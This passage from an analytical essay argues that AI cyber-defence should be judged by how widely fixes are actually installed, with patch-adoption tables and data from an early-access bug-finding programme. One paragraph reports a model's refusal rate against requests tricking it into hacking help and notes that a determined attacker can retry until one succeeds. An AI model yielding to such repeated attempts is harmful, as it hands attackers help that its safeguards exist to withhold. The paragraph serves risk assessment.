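| 87 days | All on the first day | 62% | 81% |
| 87 days | Evenly over the period | 36% | 51% |
| 107 days | All on the first day | 54% | 74% |
| 107 days | Evenly over the period | 30% | 45% |

The rows with 107 days, Moody's median for flaws with no known exploitation, are probably more realistic. Early access is supposed to let defenders find flaws before attackers do, so administrators will usually have no reports of attacks to make them patch faster.

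All of these shares cover only flaws that have a fix. By November, about seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only 12% of the bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. If those fixes came out at an even rate over that period, had a median installation time of 87 days, and each applied to the same number of machines, about 6% of the vulnerable installations would have been protected. The real figure could be quite different, because maintainers may have fixed the most widespread flaws first and automatic updates deliver some fixes within days.

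An exponential curve also overstates the later figures. If Moody's data have a long tail like Qualys's, fewer than 81% of installations would have the fix after 210 days.

In this calculation, the protected share depends only on the ratio of the head start to the median installation time, so halving the installation time has the same effect as doubling the head start. With fixes released on the first day and a four-month head start, cutting the median from 87 days to 43.5 raises the protected share from 62% to 85%. Extending the head start to seven months while keeping the 87-day median raises it to only 81%. To protect more people through early access, a company could put some of its effort into helping defenders install fixes, rather than only finding more flaws.

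The head start may also be shorter than the gap between models, because attackers can work backwards from published fixes. Ament and colleagues showed that an open-weight model could already do this for Firefox. Early access produces many public fixes at once, and each can put people who are slow to install it at risk within days, which is months before an open model catches up with the frontier.

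Attackers might also misuse a closed model after its general release. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes misuse harder, but a determined attacker can try many times. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the time defenders have.

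### Objections to counting deployment

A deployment-adjusted score depends on institutions as much as on the model. The same fix might reach every user of a webmail service within a day but only half of a hospital's machines within three months. If a model's score fell because hospitals had cut their IT staff, its developer could fairly complain that the score no longer measured the model's capability.

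Attack scores have this problem too, as the two tests of GPT-6 Astra show, and testers accept it because an attack needs a target. They could deal with it in the same way for defence, by fixing one reference fleet and running every model on it. But the simplest answer is to report ability and delivered protection separately. A benchmark score would continue to measure ability. Next to it, a developer would publish what had happened to the model's real fixes. For Anthropic's open-source work, that record would have looked like this on 2 November:

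| Stage | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched upstream | 629 |
| Fixed in a numbered release | Not counted separately |
| Installed on half of the affected machines | Unknown |

With separate figures, a reader could see that a capable model had found thousands of bugs, that most had no known patch, and that nobody had published how widely the existing patches had been deployed. With one combined number, the reader couldn't tell which of these was the problem, and a government might ask for a better model when maintainers needed more reviewers.

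Timing is a more serious difficulty, because a developer has to decide within weeks whether to release a model, while delivered protection takes months to measure. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the date of OpenAI's system card. With a median deployment time of 87 days, about one installation in ten has a fix after two weeks. By the time a full adoption curve is available, the developer may have replaced the model.

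A company therefore can't use delivered protection to decide on a first release and would have to use a simulated fleet instead. But with early access, the company must later decide when to open the model to everyone. It could set a condition in advance, for example that 80% of known installations have the fixes for the most severe flaws. A few suppliers who never update could then hold up the release indefinitely, so the company would also need a final date. The record from one model also helps with decisions about the next, since hospitals and maintainers change more slowly than models do.

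Credit for a fix is also hard to assign. An AI system may find a flaw that a person then repairs, or write a diff that a maintainer rewrites. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the bugs Anthropic found before the company reported them, so those fixes can hardly be credited to AI. A count of all fixes with some AI involvement would include many that would have happened anyway.

Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment that withholds no warnings. A company with 1,000 confirmed flaws could report all of them at once and attach an AI-written diff to a random half. If maintainers released fixes for that half sooner, the diffs would be the reason. The experiment would measure only the value of the diffs. To measure the value of finding the flaws, someone would have to withhold reports of a random selection of them, which would leave users at risk.

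Discounting a score by past adoption assumes that future adoption will be similar, and there are reasons to doubt this in 2026. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to prepare for far more patches than they are used to. If the extra work doubled the median installation time from 87 days to 174, only 38% of installations would have a fix after 120 days, compared with 62%. If AI tools for testing and installing updates halved the 87-day median, the share would be 85%. An analyst should publish results for several adoption curves and replace them as new data arrive, because a single discounted score to one decimal place would suggest far more certainty than the data allow.

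Finally, developers could raise their scores by choosing fixes that are easy to deploy. In the earlier example of a company with slow servers, 95% of the laptops but only 15% of the servers would have a fix after 30 days. A developer who wanted a good 30-day figure would look for flaws in browsers rather than in backup servers, where a break-in may do far more damage.

Part of this pressure is welcome because it would give developers a reason to write small diffs, supply backports and include tests, all of which help users as well as the score. Reporting separate figures for laptops, servers and network equipment would remove much of the reward for avoiding difficult products, and so would keeping every reported flaw in the total until somebody fixes it.

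A score based on speed could also reward reckless installation. In August, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned that faster patching could cause "operational and resilience challenges" if firms can't adapt their testing and recovery safely (Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*). An assessment should therefore count outages and rollbacks along with exposure, as in the example of the two agents. Companies may be reluctant to share those figures, because customers and regulators would also learn about failed updates.
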